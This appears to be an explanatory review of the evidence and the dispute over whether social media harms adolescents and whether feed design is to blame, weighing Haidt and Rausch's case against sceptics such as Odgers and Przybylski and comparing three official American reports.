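# Does social media harm people, and is platform design the cause? The evidence and the dispute

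## What is in dispute, and how the evidence is measured

Social media are online services where people keep a profile, post text, pictures and videos, and follow, answer or message one another. Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, X and YouTube are the best known in the West. On most of them, software picks what each user sees next, and much of the current argument is about that software and the business behind it. Critics say these services make teenagers anxious and depressed, divide citizens and spread falsehoods. The companies and many researchers reply that unhappy people may use the services more, or that the measured effects are too small to blame the services for these problems.

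In August 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed to pay $18 billion to settle with 48 American states over the effects of social media on teenagers' mental health (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). The settlement did not decide the scientific questions, which remain in dispute.

### Who uses social media, and for how long

According to Meltwater's *Digital 2027 Report* (2026), social media had 5.81 billion users worldwide in October 2026, though such counts rely on accounts, so a person with two may be counted twice. Güneş's *Dünya ortalamasını 7 saat aştık! Haftada 26 saat sosyal medyadayız* (2026), a Turkish newspaper article summarizing the same data, gives a world average of 19 hours 18 minutes a week on social media and short video, or about two and three-quarter hours a day.

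The best figures for the United States come from Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, which surveyed 5,022 adults in the first half of 2025. MarketingProfs' *Social media platform trends in the US* reports that 84% of them used YouTube and 71% used Facebook, and that about half opened each one daily. Teenagers have mostly left Facebook. Pew's *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (2025), which covers 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17, reports that about nine in ten use YouTube, at least six in ten use TikTok and Instagram, and 55% use Snapchat. Of these teenagers, 36% said they were on at least one of five big platforms "almost constantly", and 21% said this of TikTok, up from 16% in 2022.

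Time spent on social media is harder to measure, partly because people disagree about what counts. *Social media is harming adolescents* (Haidt and Rausch, 2026) puts the average American teenager's use at nearly five hours a day, including about two hours of YouTube, an hour and a half of TikTok and an hour of Instagram. The total falls to about three hours if YouTube is counted as television instead.

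### Claims that people run together

Haidt and Rausch, who work at New York University and argue that social media harms people, separate two questions that newspapers usually treat as one. The product safety question is whether ordinary use of today's platforms puts users at serious risk. The historical trends question is whether the spread of social media caused much of the decline in adolescent mental health that began in the early 2010s.

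The product safety question covers both direct and indirect harm. Direct harms include bullying, sexual approaches from strangers and sextortion (blackmail over intimate images). Haidt and Rausch know of no researcher who denies that millions of adolescents experience these every year. Researchers disagree about whether hours of ordinary use also cause indirect harm by gradually producing internalising symptoms (depression, anxiety and related distress directed inward).

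A person can believe that the platforms are unsafe and still doubt the historical claim that social media caused the decline. TikTok did not exist in 2012, so an experiment on TikTok users today tests a different product from the one teenagers took up when the decline began. Haidt and Rausch concede that present-day surveys and experiments cannot settle by themselves what caused a trend more than a decade old. A person can also accept the historical claim while doubting that the platforms are unsafe. If the damage came from teenagers no longer meeting in person, a girl with no account would suffer along with her friends, so comparisons between users and non-users would show little even though social media had caused the decline.

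The design question is whether harm comes from how the platforms are built, rather than from what people post, the user's own vulnerability or wider conditions. A design feature is a property of the product itself, such as infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications, like counts or the ranking of the feed. Someone can consider social media dangerous without blaming its design if they think, for example, that a classmate's cruel messages would hurt just as much in a plain chat app. It is also possible to think the feed is built to keep teenagers up at night and yet doubt that it makes them ill. Teenagers themselves seem to distinguish lost sleep from poor mental health. *Teens’ Experiences on TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat* (Faverio, Park and Gottfried, 2026) found that 37% of teenage TikTok users said the app hurt their sleep, while 9% said it hurt their mental health and 19% said it helped.

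Claims about politics also cover several distinct effects. Ranking may change which news people see, people may come to dislike the other side more (affective polarisation, as distinct from disagreement over policy), and false stories may spread further or be more widely believed. None of these effects implies another. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 American election. In those experiments, the choice of algorithm strongly changed what people saw and clicked but had limited short-run effects on their attitudes.

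### How a feed earns its money

Social media is free to use, and advertisers pay for users' attention. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta (2026) earned $59.36 billion of its $60.80 billion revenue from advertising, just under 98%. It showed 14% more ads than a year earlier and charged 12% more for each, which together account for about all of the 27% rise in advertising revenue it reported. Daily users grew by only 3%, so the average user saw roughly 11% more ads. These figures do not show how much of that increase came from people spending more time on Meta's platforms and how much from seeing more ads in the same time. Meta tells investors that its results depend on keeping up "engagement levels".

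Engagement is what a platform can record of a user's attention: time spent, clicks, likes, replies, shares and return visits. Engagement-based ranking orders a feed by a model's prediction of how likely the user is to engage with each item. Twitter, now X, published its version in 2023, and Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* describes this as the first release of such a formula by a major platform. For every candidate post, a model estimates the probability that this user will like it, reply to it, share it and so on. The software multiplies each probability by a fixed weight, adds up the products and sorts the posts by the total:

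score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

The weights are a business decision, and Twitter's heavily favoured replies. According to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP), a like counted for half a retweet and a reply for 27 retweets, which made one reply worth 54 likes. X has since changed how it predicts engagement. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* describes how the January 2026 code replaced the hand-written rules with a single large model that learns from each user's history. X still computes the final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagement.

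To see how this can go wrong, suppose a user's feed has room for one post at the top, and the software must choose between a clear guide to reading an electricity bill and a stranger's insult to the user's town.

| | Weight | Guide | Insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Chance of a share | 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Chance of a reply | 15 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| **Score** | | **0.45** | **1.35** |
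| Readers who say it was worth their time | none | 80% | 20% |

The insult scores three times as high as the guide because people reply to insults and the formula leaves out the last row. If the weight of a reply is cut from 15 to 2, the guide comes out just ahead, 0.32 to 0.31. If the weight stays at 15 but the formula adds a prediction of whether the reader will call the post worth the time, the guide wins once that prediction has a weight above 1.5. So engagement-based ranking can push down posts that people say they value, and how far depends on the weights the company chooses. Researchers have had to test on live feeds whether this happens in practice.

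Rankings also reinforce themselves, since people mostly click what is near the top and those clicks then count as popularity. D'Ignazi and colleagues modelled this loop with a list of news articles. Each click adds one point to an article, and in the most engagement-heavy setting a click followed by a "highlight", their stand-in for a like or a share, adds 101. People with extreme views highlight more than moderates do, so the articles they favour rise to the top, where moderates then see them. When hundreds of participants used such a list, the combination of rewarding highlights and personalising the ranking shifted clicks towards the extremes. The experiment did not measure whether anyone's opinions changed.

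### What each kind of study can show

The simplest method is to ask people whether social media harms them. Their answers are good evidence of what they notice, which may be enough for something like a threatening message. The answers are much weaker evidence about depression, because nobody can observe how they would have felt without the app. They also depend on who is asked. In the Pew survey, 28% of teenage TikTok users said they spent too much time on the app, while 44% of parents said so of their own child.

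In a cross-sectional survey, researchers measure social media use and symptoms separately, at a single date, without asking participants whether social media harms them. Use and symptoms are usually correlated, but this can happen even if social media does no harm.

Social media use and depression can be linked without one causing the other if a third factor affects both, which is called confounding. In an invented group of 200 teenagers, half come from homes full of conflict. Of these 100, 80 are heavy users, compared with 20 of the other 100. Depression affects 30% of the teenagers from homes with conflict and 10% of the rest, however much they use social media. As a result, 26 of the 100 heavy users are depressed, compared with 14 of the 100 light users. Heavy users are almost twice as likely to be depressed, even though social media has no effect on depression in this example. Researchers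 can correct for home conflict only if they have measured it, and the same is true of any other confounding factor.

A correlation can also arise from reverse causation, in which the supposed effect produces the supposed cause. For example, 100 teenagers might all spend two hours a day online. Twenty then become depressed for unrelated reasons, stop going out and start spending five hours a day online. A survey the following month would find that every five-hour user is depressed and no two-hour user is.

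A longitudinal study follows the same people over time and shows which change came first. If, among teenagers who started out equally well, heavier users in one year have more symptoms the next, reverse causation becomes a less likely explanation. Confounding is harder to rule out because an event such as a divorce can raise a child's screen time in March and her symptoms in September. The psychologist Candice Odgers reads the longitudinal studies as showing that troubled teenagers turn to social media, but Haidt and Rausch reply that the studies she cites do not support that.

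A randomised experiment assigns people by chance either to cut back on social media or to carry on as usual. With enough people, chance spreads unhappy homes and existing depression evenly across the two groups, so a later difference between them is caused by the assignment. This is the best available way to test cause and effect, but it has limits in this field. Participants know whether they have given up Instagram, and if they expect to feel better they may report that they do. Most trials last days or weeks, so we learn little from them about the effects of five years of use from the age of 12. Each participant also quits while their friends stay online, so the trials miss spillovers, the effects of one person's use on other people.

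Natural experiments can measure those wider effects. They use a change that nobody randomised, such as Facebook's staggered arrival at American colleges between 2004 and 2006, or the spread of fast broadband from region to region. Researchers compare places that already have the service with places still waiting for it. The method assumes that the early and late places would otherwise have changed in the same way, and that the service brought only the thing under study. Broadband fits the second assumption poorly. One study of its expansion in the United States found that wellbeing improved, which the researchers attributed mainly to a stronger local economy with more jobs.

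### What "small" means

Researchers report the results of experiments as an effect size, written d or g, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals' scores spread. The g version corrects for small samples. Haidt and Rausch cite a pooled analysis of 32 experiments in which restricting social media improved wellbeing by g = 0.22. On the Warwick–Edinburgh scale, a common wellbeing questionnaire, the average is about 51 and the standard deviation about 7, so the gain is about 1.5 points. The average person who cut back ended up better off than about 59% of those who carried on, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

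Surveys report a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1 and describes how closely two measures move together. A correlation alone doesn't show cause. A 2022 review of 226 studies by Jeff Hancock and colleagues, which both camps quote, found r = 0.13 between social media use and depression and r = 0.18 for anxiety. Squaring r gives the share of variance, which is how much of the variation between people in one measure goes with variation in the other. For depression that is 0.13 × 0.13, or 1.7%. The same correlation can look more serious when it is expressed as numbers of people. If teenagers are split into halves by social media use and again by symptoms, and the correlation between the two splits is 0.13, then 56 or 57 of every 100 heavier users are in the half with more symptoms, compared with 43 or 44 of every 100 lighter users.

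A small shift in the average can also greatly change how many people have very low scores. On the Warwick–Edinburgh scale, a score below 41 indicates probable clinical depression. If scores follow a bell curve, 7.7% of people fall below that line. If everyone's score rose by a point and a half, 5.0% would, about a third fewer. Haidt and Rausch use this reasoning to argue that the effects are big enough to justify changes in policy. Their arithmetic is right, but the argument assumes that everyone gains the same amount, and that a benefit found in volunteers over a few weeks would last and would apply to everyone else. The same average gain could come from one user in ten improving enormously while the other nine stayed the same, and a government deciding on policy would want to know which had happened.

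Veiga reports that Meta's apps alone have 3.64 billion daily users, so a harm that affected even one in a thousand of them would reach more than 3.5 million people. But this calculation only makes sense once the effect is known to be causal, and confounding can produce small correlations most easily. Among the 200 invented teenagers, heavy use and depression have a correlation of 0.15, even though social media hurt none of them.

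## The case that social media is an unsafe product for the young

Haidt and Rausch argue that the big platforms, as companies now design them and teenagers now use them, are dangerous consumer products. Their fullest statement is a chapter in the 2026 World Happiness Report, an annual comparison of wellbeing across countries, where they say they are "making the case for the prosecution". Haidt, a social psychologist, had already made the argument to a general audience in *The Anxious Generation* (2024). He credits the psychologist Jean Twenge with raising the alarm first, in a 2017 magazine article that asked whether smartphones had destroyed a generation.

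Haidt and Rausch define a product as unsafe if ordinary use either puts young people at substantially higher risk of mental health problems or regularly exposes them to serious direct harm. A reader could therefore reject every study linking social media to depression and still agree that it is unsafe, because strangers proposition 14-year-olds on Instagram.

They offer seven lines of evidence. Three are testimony from young people, from the adults around them, and from company staff and documents. The other four are cross-sectional surveys, longitudinal studies, experiments in which people cut back on social media, and natural experiments, mostly on the spread of fast internet. They think all four kinds of research show harm, especially to girls and heavy users, but that the testimony alone would settle the product safety question.

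Haidt and Rausch say their seven lines of evidence are independent, and how much the lines add to one another depends on whether that is true. Suppose a reader starts at even odds that social media is harmful, and each of three groups of witnesses is twice as likely to blame it if it is harmful as if it is harmless. If the groups formed their views separately, the odds of harm rise to 8 to 1, or 89%. If all three took their views from the same newspaper articles, they count as one group, and the odds are 2 to 1, or 67%. Independence is easier to accept for Italian hospital records and an experiment on young Americans than for parents and teachers who follow the same news.

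### The standard of proof

Haidt and Rausch ask their readers to act as the jury in a civil trial, where the plaintiff must show only that a claim is more likely true than false. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt because convicting an innocent person is much worse than acquitting a guilty one. Haidt argued in *Why Some Researchers Think I’m Wrong About Social Media and Mental Illness* (2023) that his critics were applying the criminal standard to a question of product safety. One of them, Aaron Brown, had written that he distrusts any field of research that cannot show at least a threefold effect. Under that rule, parents would have to disregard evidence that heavy use doubles a girl's risk of depression.

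Haidt also equates the criminal standard with the usual statistical threshold, p < 0.05, and the civil one with a probability above 50%. But a p-value measures how often chance alone would produce a result at least as strong if social media had no effect, while the civil standard concerns how likely the claim is to be true. A badly confounded study can easily reach p < 0.05 and still provide little evidence that the claim is true. The legal comparison holds without this step, because it depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be.

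If governments wrongly restrict a safe product, Haidt and Rausch say, children wait until 16 to open an account. If governments wrongly clear a harmful one, millions of children suffer more mental illness, self-harm and abuse. Call the cost of the first mistake B, the cost of the second H, and the probability that social media is harmful p. Restricting it is the better bet when

p × H > (1 − p) × B, which means p > B ÷ (B + H).

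If clearing a harmful product is as bad as restricting a safe one, the threshold for restriction is a 50% probability of harm, the civil standard. If it is four times as bad, the threshold falls to 20%. So if Haidt and Rausch are right about how bad each mistake would be, they could ask for a lower standard of proof than they do. They mention in a note that parents and legislators often use a lower one, the precautionary principle, which favours preventive action once there is credible evidence of possible harm.

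Critics answer that B is larger than this, because a teenager kept off social media loses contact and support. *Teens, Social Media and Mental Health* (Faverio, Anderson and Park, 2025), a Pew survey of 1,391 Americans aged 13 to 17 and their parents, provides evidence for this. In the survey, 74% of the teenagers said social media made them feel more connected to their friends' lives, and 52% said it made them feel they had people who would support them through tough times. Among Black teenagers, 26% felt this support "a lot", compared with 12% of White teenagers, so a restriction would probably burden some groups more than others.

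Haidt and Rausch reply that young people have plenty of other ways to keep in touch, online and in person. It is less clear whether they would use them. Savanta's *Children's Wellbeing Online*, a survey for the British government, asked 9,017 people aged 10 to 21 what they would do more of without social media. The most common answer was watching television or films (63%), and 46% said seeing friends in person. When asked about the effects of a ban for under-16s, they most often expected children to get round it, and next most often to feel upset and left out.

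Haidt and Rausch also say the benefits of social media are beside the point, since teenagers would report benefits from alcohol too. That is a fair argument about whether the product is safe, because people can enjoy a dangerous product. But the benefits still matter in deciding how much evidence a restriction needs, because a mistaken restriction would take them away.

### What young people say about their own lives

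In the 2024 Pew survey, 19% of teenagers said social media hurt their mental health, about 10% said it helped, and half said it did neither. Girls were more likely than boys to report harm (25% against 14%) and to say that what they saw made them feel worse about their own lives (34% against 20%). Haidt and Rausch argue that a product is unsafe if a substantial share of its users are harmed, even when most are not.

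Teenagers give milder answers when Pew asks about one app at a time. In a Pew survey published in 2026, Faverio and colleagues found that about seven in ten teenage users of TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat called their experience on each app mostly positive, and 3% called it mostly negative. Both surveys can be right, because a teenager may blame social media as a whole without blaming any single app.

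Haidt and Rausch put more weight on regret. With their help, The Harris Poll (2024) asked 1,006 Americans aged 18 to 27 whether they wished various products had never been invented.

| Product | Agree | Of whom strongly |
|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | 22% |
| TikTok | 47% | 25% |
| Snapchat | 43% | 19% |
| Social media in general | 40% | 11% |
| Facebook | 37% | 15% |
| Instagram | 34% | 13% |
| Smartphones | 21% | 7% |
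| Messaging apps | 19% | 8% |
| YouTube | 15% | 6% |

According to Fortune, Haidt takes the lowest regret figures to mean that this generation does not much regret the internet's basic uses, such as communication and storytelling. But he and Rausch count YouTube as social media, and it is the platform young adults regret least, even though their figures show that teenagers spend more time on it than on TikTok or Instagram. Men were also more likely than women to wish TikTok did not exist (55% against 39%). This fits poorly with the idea that the harm falls mainly on girls, though men may dislike TikTok for other reasons.

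Haidt and Rausch write that a third to a half of young adults wish that platforms they use for five or more hours a day had never existed. The Harris Poll tables do not support this. Everyone in the sample answered the question, including people who may never have opened X, and only 47% reported spending five or more hours a day on all social media together. Of the same respondents, 52% said social media had been good for them and 29% said it had been bad. Tubefilter (2026) reports a later Harris Poll in which a quarter of this generation wished TikTok had never existed. That might be a fall from the 47% who agreed in 2024, or it might match the 25% who strongly agreed that year.

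British surveys show similar regret. The research group More in Common polled 1,675 people aged 16 to 24 for *Public attitudes to smartphones, social media, and online safety* (2025). In the poll, 55% thought life would be better if under-16s were banned from social media, 22% thought it would be worse, and 78% would try to delay a child of their own using social media for as long as possible. More in Common presented this under the heading that young people would be happier if social media didn't exist, which is a bigger claim than the question supports.

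Most of these respondents were too old to be affected by the ban. In Savanta's sample, 40% of those aged 16 to 21 supported a full ban, but only 29% of the whole group, aged 10 and over, did, so support among under-16s must be below 29%. The American sample opposed a legal ban by 43% to 36%. Haidt and Rausch have good evidence that many young people would rather everyone waited, but it is not clear that most would.

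### Parents, teachers and clinicians

Parents blame social media more than their children do. Haidt and Rausch cite Pew's finding that 44% of parents consider it the worst influence on teenagers' mental health. Pew asked only the roughly 89% of parents who were at least somewhat concerned about teenagers' mental health, so the share of all parents is about 39%. The same calculation for teenagers gives 17%.

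In a survey of 1,013 American parents, The Harris Poll found that 63% wished TikTok had never been invented, about the same as for guns (62%) and more than for alcohol (57%). Only 9% said the same about bicycles. But 71% thought their own child had started using social media at the right age. Some of the regret may come from feeling pressured, as 54% said they had to allow social media because so many other families already had.

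The British government asked two groups of parents of 10- to 15-year-olds whether they agreed that, for their child, the benefits of social media outweigh the risks. In a representative panel of 2,275, 42% agreed and 25% disagreed. Among 19,810 parents who followed an open link on a government website, 11% agreed and 83% disagreed. The second group's larger size doesn't make it more representative, because people with strong feelings seek out public consultations.

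Haidt and Rausch also cite evidence from schools. In a 2024 NBC survey of 559 American principals, 42% firmly believed that smartphones and social media were major causes of worsening student mental health, while 1.3% thought the concern overblown. Among 2,889 members of the National Education Association, the largest American teaching union, 84% said social media use contributed to students' mental health problems, and 92% said a lack of parental involvement did. Teachers are well placed to notice tired, distracted pupils and quarrels that began online, but they are less able to know why a particular pupil is depressed.

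According to court documents, Meta surveyed more than 1,000 psychiatrists, psychologists, therapists and social workers, of whom 81% said social media made anxiety disorders worse in their patients and 78% said the same of depression. Clinicians are trained observers with many cases to compare, but they see only people who are already unwell. Their answers are therefore better evidence of whether social media aggravates an illness than of whether it starts one in a healthy teenager.

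### Whether people can tell what is hurting them

One objection to this testimony is that people repeat what they have heard. According to documents from a lawsuit, Meta dismissed one of its own experiments on these grounds, as tainted by the "existing media narrative". Pew's surveys lend the objection some support. Between 2022 and 2024 the share of teenagers who thought social media mostly harmed people their age rose from 32% to 48%, but there was little or no change in the shares who said it made them feel excluded, overwhelmed by drama, under pressure to post or worse about their lives. In 2024 only 14% said it mostly harmed them personally, up from 9% in 2022.

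Haidt and Rausch answer by comparing some effects of social media to allergies. People are poor judges of what gave them cancer, because the cause lies years back, but they are good at working out which food gives them a rash. They say some effects of social media also appear within minutes, and users can watch what happens as they use more or less of it. They add that parents describe changes in their own children, which makes this different from the 1950s panic over comic books.

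The comparison works well for some complaints. A girl who feels worse about her body each time she opens Instagram, or a boy who is still scrolling at two in the morning, has had plenty of chances to notice the connection. It works badly for depression, which Haidt and Rausch themselves say builds up gradually.

### Sexual advances, blackmail and bullying

Evidence of direct harms largely avoids this problem, because victims only have to report that something happened. The best figures come from an internal Instagram survey of more than 200,000 users, led by Arturo Béjar, who later became a whistleblower. Among those aged 13 to 15, 13% had received unwanted sexual advances on the platform in the previous seven days, and 28% had seen bullying there. *The Case Against Social Media* (2026), a short version of the case in Haidt's newsletter After Babel, adds that 10.8% had themselves been bullied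 that week. This is some of the strongest evidence in the case, because the questions were concrete and the period was short enough to remember.

Other sources also indicate that such experiences are common. In Pew's newest survey, about three in ten teenage Snapchat users, and about one in five on Instagram or TikTok, said someone there had called them an offensive name, spread a rumour about them or physically threatened them. Snap, which owns Snapchat, was receiving around 10,000 user reports of sextortion a month in 2022, and its staff thought these were a small fraction of all cases. Another internal Instagram survey, of 50,590 users in ten countries, found that 37% of teenage girls often or always saw posts that made them feel worse about their bodies, compared with 26% of all users.

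Haidt and Rausch are less careful when they scale these rates up to the United States. They apply Béjar's 13% to the 39 million Americans aged 10 to 19 who use any platform and get 5.7 million victims of sexual advances a week. But 13% of 39 million is 5.1 million, and the rate is for Instagram users aged 13 to 15. About 13 million Americans are that age. If six in ten of them use Instagram, as Pew's figures for teenagers suggest, there are about one million victims a week. That number is shocking for any consumer product and is enough to support the argument.

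Their overall estimate, that social media directly harms more than ten million young Americans each year, is harder to interpret. The direct harms they count include lost sleep, which affects 17.5 million, and problematic use, which affects nearly four million, and these groups overlap. The estimate also doesn't show how many of these people would have been harmed without social media. A classmate who bullies on Snapchat would often find another way to bully, but an adult stranger looking for children to blackmail would find it much harder without the apps.

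### Puberty

Haidt and Rausch think most studies understate the damage because they look at the wrong ages. The brain is especially malleable during puberty, which usually begins between 9 and 11 and ends by 15 or 16, and they argue that habits formed then could have permanent effects. In an extreme hypothetical from Haidt's essay, Instagram harms only girls who become addicted to it in the first two years of puberty, but harms all of them for life. Studies that ask college students how many hours they currently use it would detect almost none of this enormous harm.

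The example shows that a small correlation is compatible with great harm, but it is equally compatible with none, so the claim needs evidence of its own. Haidt and Rausch cite research led by the psychologist Amy Orben in which the link between hours of use and poor mental health was strongest at 11 to 13 for girls and at 14 to 15 for boys. They take this as a reason to set the minimum age no lower than 16. But the link is a correlation, and it could arise because poor mental health leads to heavier use. The experiments in which people cut back cannot settle the question either, because an improvement within weeks suggests a reversible effect, while Haidt's hypothesis is about a lasting one. Researchers could not ethically test that hypothesis by assigning some children to Instagram at 10 and keeping others off it until 16.

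### From an unsafe product to the decline of the 2010s

On historical trends, Haidt and Rausch reason that if ordinary use harms millions of teenagers a year, the harm is large enough to show up in national statistics. They add that the decline in adolescent mental health began soon after teenagers moved their social lives onto smartphones. Haidt has also argued that no rival explanation fits so many countries at once. Haidt and Rausch consider it highly plausible that social media helped cause the decline, but accept that this is harder to prove than their claim about product safety.

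A large number of victims is not enough to support the inference. National averages reflect harm minus benefit, and some of the teenagers in these surveys say social media helps them. Only harm that was new in the 2010s would raise the averages, yet nearly all the testimony describes platforms of the 2020s. A review for the British government, DSIT's *Understanding the impact of smartphones and social media on children*, warns that public debate often conflates effects on individuals with effects on populations. In the newsletter version, Haidt and Rausch replace the historical question with a "Population Harm Question" about whether the platforms are harming whole populations now. Present-day surveys can do more to answer that question.

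## The case that the causal claim is not established

Few of the researchers who dispute the causal claim say that social media is safe. The best known of these critics is Candice Odgers of the University of California, Irvine, who reviewed Jonathan Haidt's *The Anxious Generation* for *Nature*. In *The great rewiring, unplugged* (2024), she wrote that there is no evidence that the platforms are rewiring children's brains or driving an epidemic of mental illness. She rejected Haidt's diagnosis and the age limits he bases on it, but she called for considerable reforms to the platforms and thought his proposals for stricter moderation and age-aware design were reasonable.

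### Lines that rise together

Haidt's book shows graphs in which technology use and adolescent mental illness rise together. On the first day of her graduate statistics class, Odgers draws similar pairs of lines on the board, and within minutes her students explain how one caused the other.

Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025), in *From Social Media to Artificial Intelligence*, call this habit "mono-causal technological determinism", meaning attributing a complicated trend to a single invention. Their co-author Andrew Przybylski, of the Oxford Internet Institute, is another leading sceptic. They argue that such reasoning ignores reverse causation and confounding factors such as inequality or a pandemic. They add that the link between adolescents' wellbeing and their use of social media and smartphones did not strengthen between 2005 and 2017. One would expect it to have strengthened if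 the newer products were more harmful.

This warning weakens the popular version of the claim more than the scholarly one. Haidt and Rausch say that social media helped cause the decline, which leaves room for other causes.

### Small links, and which comes first

Odgers writes that hundreds of researchers have searched for the large effects Haidt suggests and have found effects that are small, mixed or absent. Sceptics most often quote a figure from a 2019 study of more than 350,000 adolescents. Technology use explained 0.4% of the variation in their wellbeing, about as much as eating potatoes, according to Platformer's *What a big study of teens says about social media*. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06, about half the 0.13 that Hancock's team found for depression.

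The psychologist Christopher Ferguson goes further. In *A New Study Finds Reducing Social Media Time Doesn’t Improve Mental Health* (2026), he argues that time on social media predicts basically nothing once researchers control for neuroticism, family and school. But these controls can remove part of the effect being measured. If social media makes a girl more anxious, for example, comparing her only with equally neurotic girls hides some of that harm.

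Mansfield and colleagues examined 25 prominent reviews and found that the links between social media use and harm vary widely between studies and rest mostly on cross-sectional surveys. In two of the pooled analyses, the effects or the differences between studies shrank as study quality rose, as one would expect if poor methods were producing some of the effect.

Odgers addresses the direction of causation with her own studies, which have followed thousands of 10- to 14-year-olds since 2008. Platformer's *Why social media bans are gaining steam* summarises an April 2026 talk in which she said that depressed girls used social media more, but that using it did not seem to predict later depression.

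The anthropologist Olympia Campbell (2026), who also opposes bans, cites a summary of 24 longitudinal studies. Nine found no overall relationship, eight found that heavier use led to worse mental health, six found this only in some groups, such as girls or heavy users, and one found the opposite. If social media had no effect at all, chance should have produced about as many studies showing benefit as harm, unless researchers left unwelcome results unpublished. The tally fits a small, uneven effect better than it fits Odgers's view that the influence runs only one way.

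Sceptics agree that experiments are the best test but think the existing ones are poor. In a 2026 article led by Monika Neff Lind, Odgers and her colleagues found that 40% of experiments on restricting social media reported no effect or a harmful one. Science Media Centre Spain's *A study claims that social media bans for teenagers lack evidence* (2026) collected reactions from outside experts. José César Perales, a psychologist at the University of Granada, noted that the youngest participants were 16, so the results provide little evidence about the children governments want to keep off the platforms. Josep Maria Suelves, a public health researcher, pointed out that most of the experiments found benefits.

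### The cost of a wrong diagnosis

Odgers's deeper worry is that governments will respond to the wrong cause of young people's distress. In her review she lists other pressures on young Americans, including guns, violence, discrimination, the opioid epidemic, and an economic shock in 2008 from which the poorest fifth of families had not recovered. In her talk she added that parental overdose deaths more than doubled between 2011 and 2021, and that a caregiver's mental health is among the strongest predictors of how a child fares. Several of these pressures are particular to the United States, and whether any rival explanation fits the trend across countries is a separate dispute.

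American schools average one psychologist for every 1,119 students. Odgers proposes taxing the platforms to hire counsellors and build drop-in centres. That proposal weakens her claim that the focus on social media distracts from real causes, since a government could do all of this and also set an age limit.

Her better argument is that once the law bars under-16s from Instagram, Meta has less reason to make it safe for the many who will use it anyway. Teenagers, she says, are "just too clever for bans." The UCI School of Social Ecology, where Odgers works, reports her view that early evidence from Australia, which has banned accounts for under-16s, supports this.

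Platformer, a technology newsletter, complained that her talk did not seriously discuss direct harms. The omission matters because counsellors would reach a blackmail victim only after the blackmail had happened.

### Three official reports

American authorities have also disagreed. Three published reports on social media and adolescents in 2023 and 2024: the Surgeon General's office, which issues the federal government's public health warnings; the American Psychological Association (APA), a professional body; and the National Academies, which Congress chartered to give scientific advice.

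| | Length | Conclusion | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon General (2023) | 25 pages | Too little evidence to call the platforms sufficiently safe | Limit access and strengthen minimum ages |
| APA (2023 and 2024) | 6 and 11 pages | Social media is not inherently good or bad for the young | Change risky features, set industry standards, monitor children's use |
| National Academies (2024) | 287 pages | Research does not support the conclusion that social media changes adolescent health at the population level | Be cautious about strict age limits; weigh benefits and individual differences |

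Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026), in *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, asked how these bodies had reached such different conclusions about the same field. They extracted 617 unique peer-reviewed articles from the three reference lists and used AI to classify their abstracts. Of these, 355 were mainly about the effects of social media, and only 59 of those used a method that could plausibly show cause. The mix of methods and topics did not differ significantly between the reports.

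The three reports did cite mostly different articles. Four of the 617 articles (0.6%) appeared in all three reports, and 24 (4%) appeared in more than one. The low overlap is less striking because the Surgeon General's office cited only 64 journal articles. Even if the other two bodies had cited all 64, the overlap could not have exceeded about 12%.

Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski attribute the different conclusions mainly to how each body handled its evidence. The APA wrote that infinite scroll is particularly risky for young people because they are less able than adults to stop. It cited a study of self-control among Mexican-American teenagers that reached no conclusion about social media. For a claim about the lack of time limits, it cited research on laptops in classrooms. The Surgeon General's office cited a paper to show that graphic posts can normalise self-harm, but omitted the paper's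 finding that users also encouraged one another to stop and seek treatment. Citation errors as serious as the APA's were rare.

The three bodies also differed in how strongly they worded their claims. The APA stated without a source that engagement metrics "likely lead to problematic use", while the Surgeon General's office called children "unknowing participants in a decades-long experiment". The National Academies' committee regularly reported results that complicated its own position, such as a finding that students barred from using laptops in college classes learned no better, and perhaps learned less because some stopped attending. About a fifth of the APA's references were to work by members of its own advisory panel, compared with 3% for the National Academies.

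Przybylski is a party to the dispute, and the report he and Lloyd-Hurwitz rate highest is the one closest to his own view. One researcher did most of the close reading, and they say it was not a full audit. But readers can check the examples, and the APA's are hard to defend.

The Surgeon General's office found too little evidence that social media is safe, while the National Academies' committee found too little evidence that it harms whole populations. These findings can both be true of the same research. The two bodies disagreed about who must prove what, so careless citation cannot explain the whole disagreement. Haidt and Rausch try to settle the question of who must prove what with their civil standard of proof.

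### Comics, television and video games

Sceptics often add that adults have been wrong in similar worries before. Mansfield and colleagues list waves of concern over television, home video games, online games, social media and smartphones. They fear that people will one day see the worry about social media as we now see the worry about comics and Dungeons & Dragons.

Past alarms affect how likely the case seems before a reader looks at the evidence. In the earlier example, three independent groups of witnesses moved a reader from even odds to 8 to 1. A reader who thinks only one in ten alarms about new media proved right would start at 1 to 9, and the same witnesses would bring that reader to 8 to 9, a probability of 47%. Past alarms can therefore justify asking for more evidence before believing the case, but they cannot show that it is false.

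The one-in-ten figure is also hard to justify, because people tend to call an alarm a panic only after it has turned out wrong. Lists of panics leave out the warnings about cigarettes, which were right. Social media also differs from comic books, because strangers can use it to proposition children and platforms rearrange what they show to hold children's attention.

Ferguson compares research on social media with earlier research on video games. For a time, most studies seemed to link violent games to aggression. Then researchers began to preregister their studies, committing to a method and an analysis before seeing the data, and the link disappeared. If the same is true of social media, preregistered experiments should find smaller effects than other experiments. Ferguson says the evidence against social media was never as consistent as the evidence against games once seemed, and he cites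 a preregistered replication from 2026 that found no benefit from cutting back.

From 2011 to 2021, South Korea barred under-16s from online games between midnight and 6 a.m. According to Mansfield and colleagues, research suggests that the law had no effect. This is a reason to doubt that age limits and curfews work, whether or not the products they restrict are harmful.

### Whether the sceptics ask for too much

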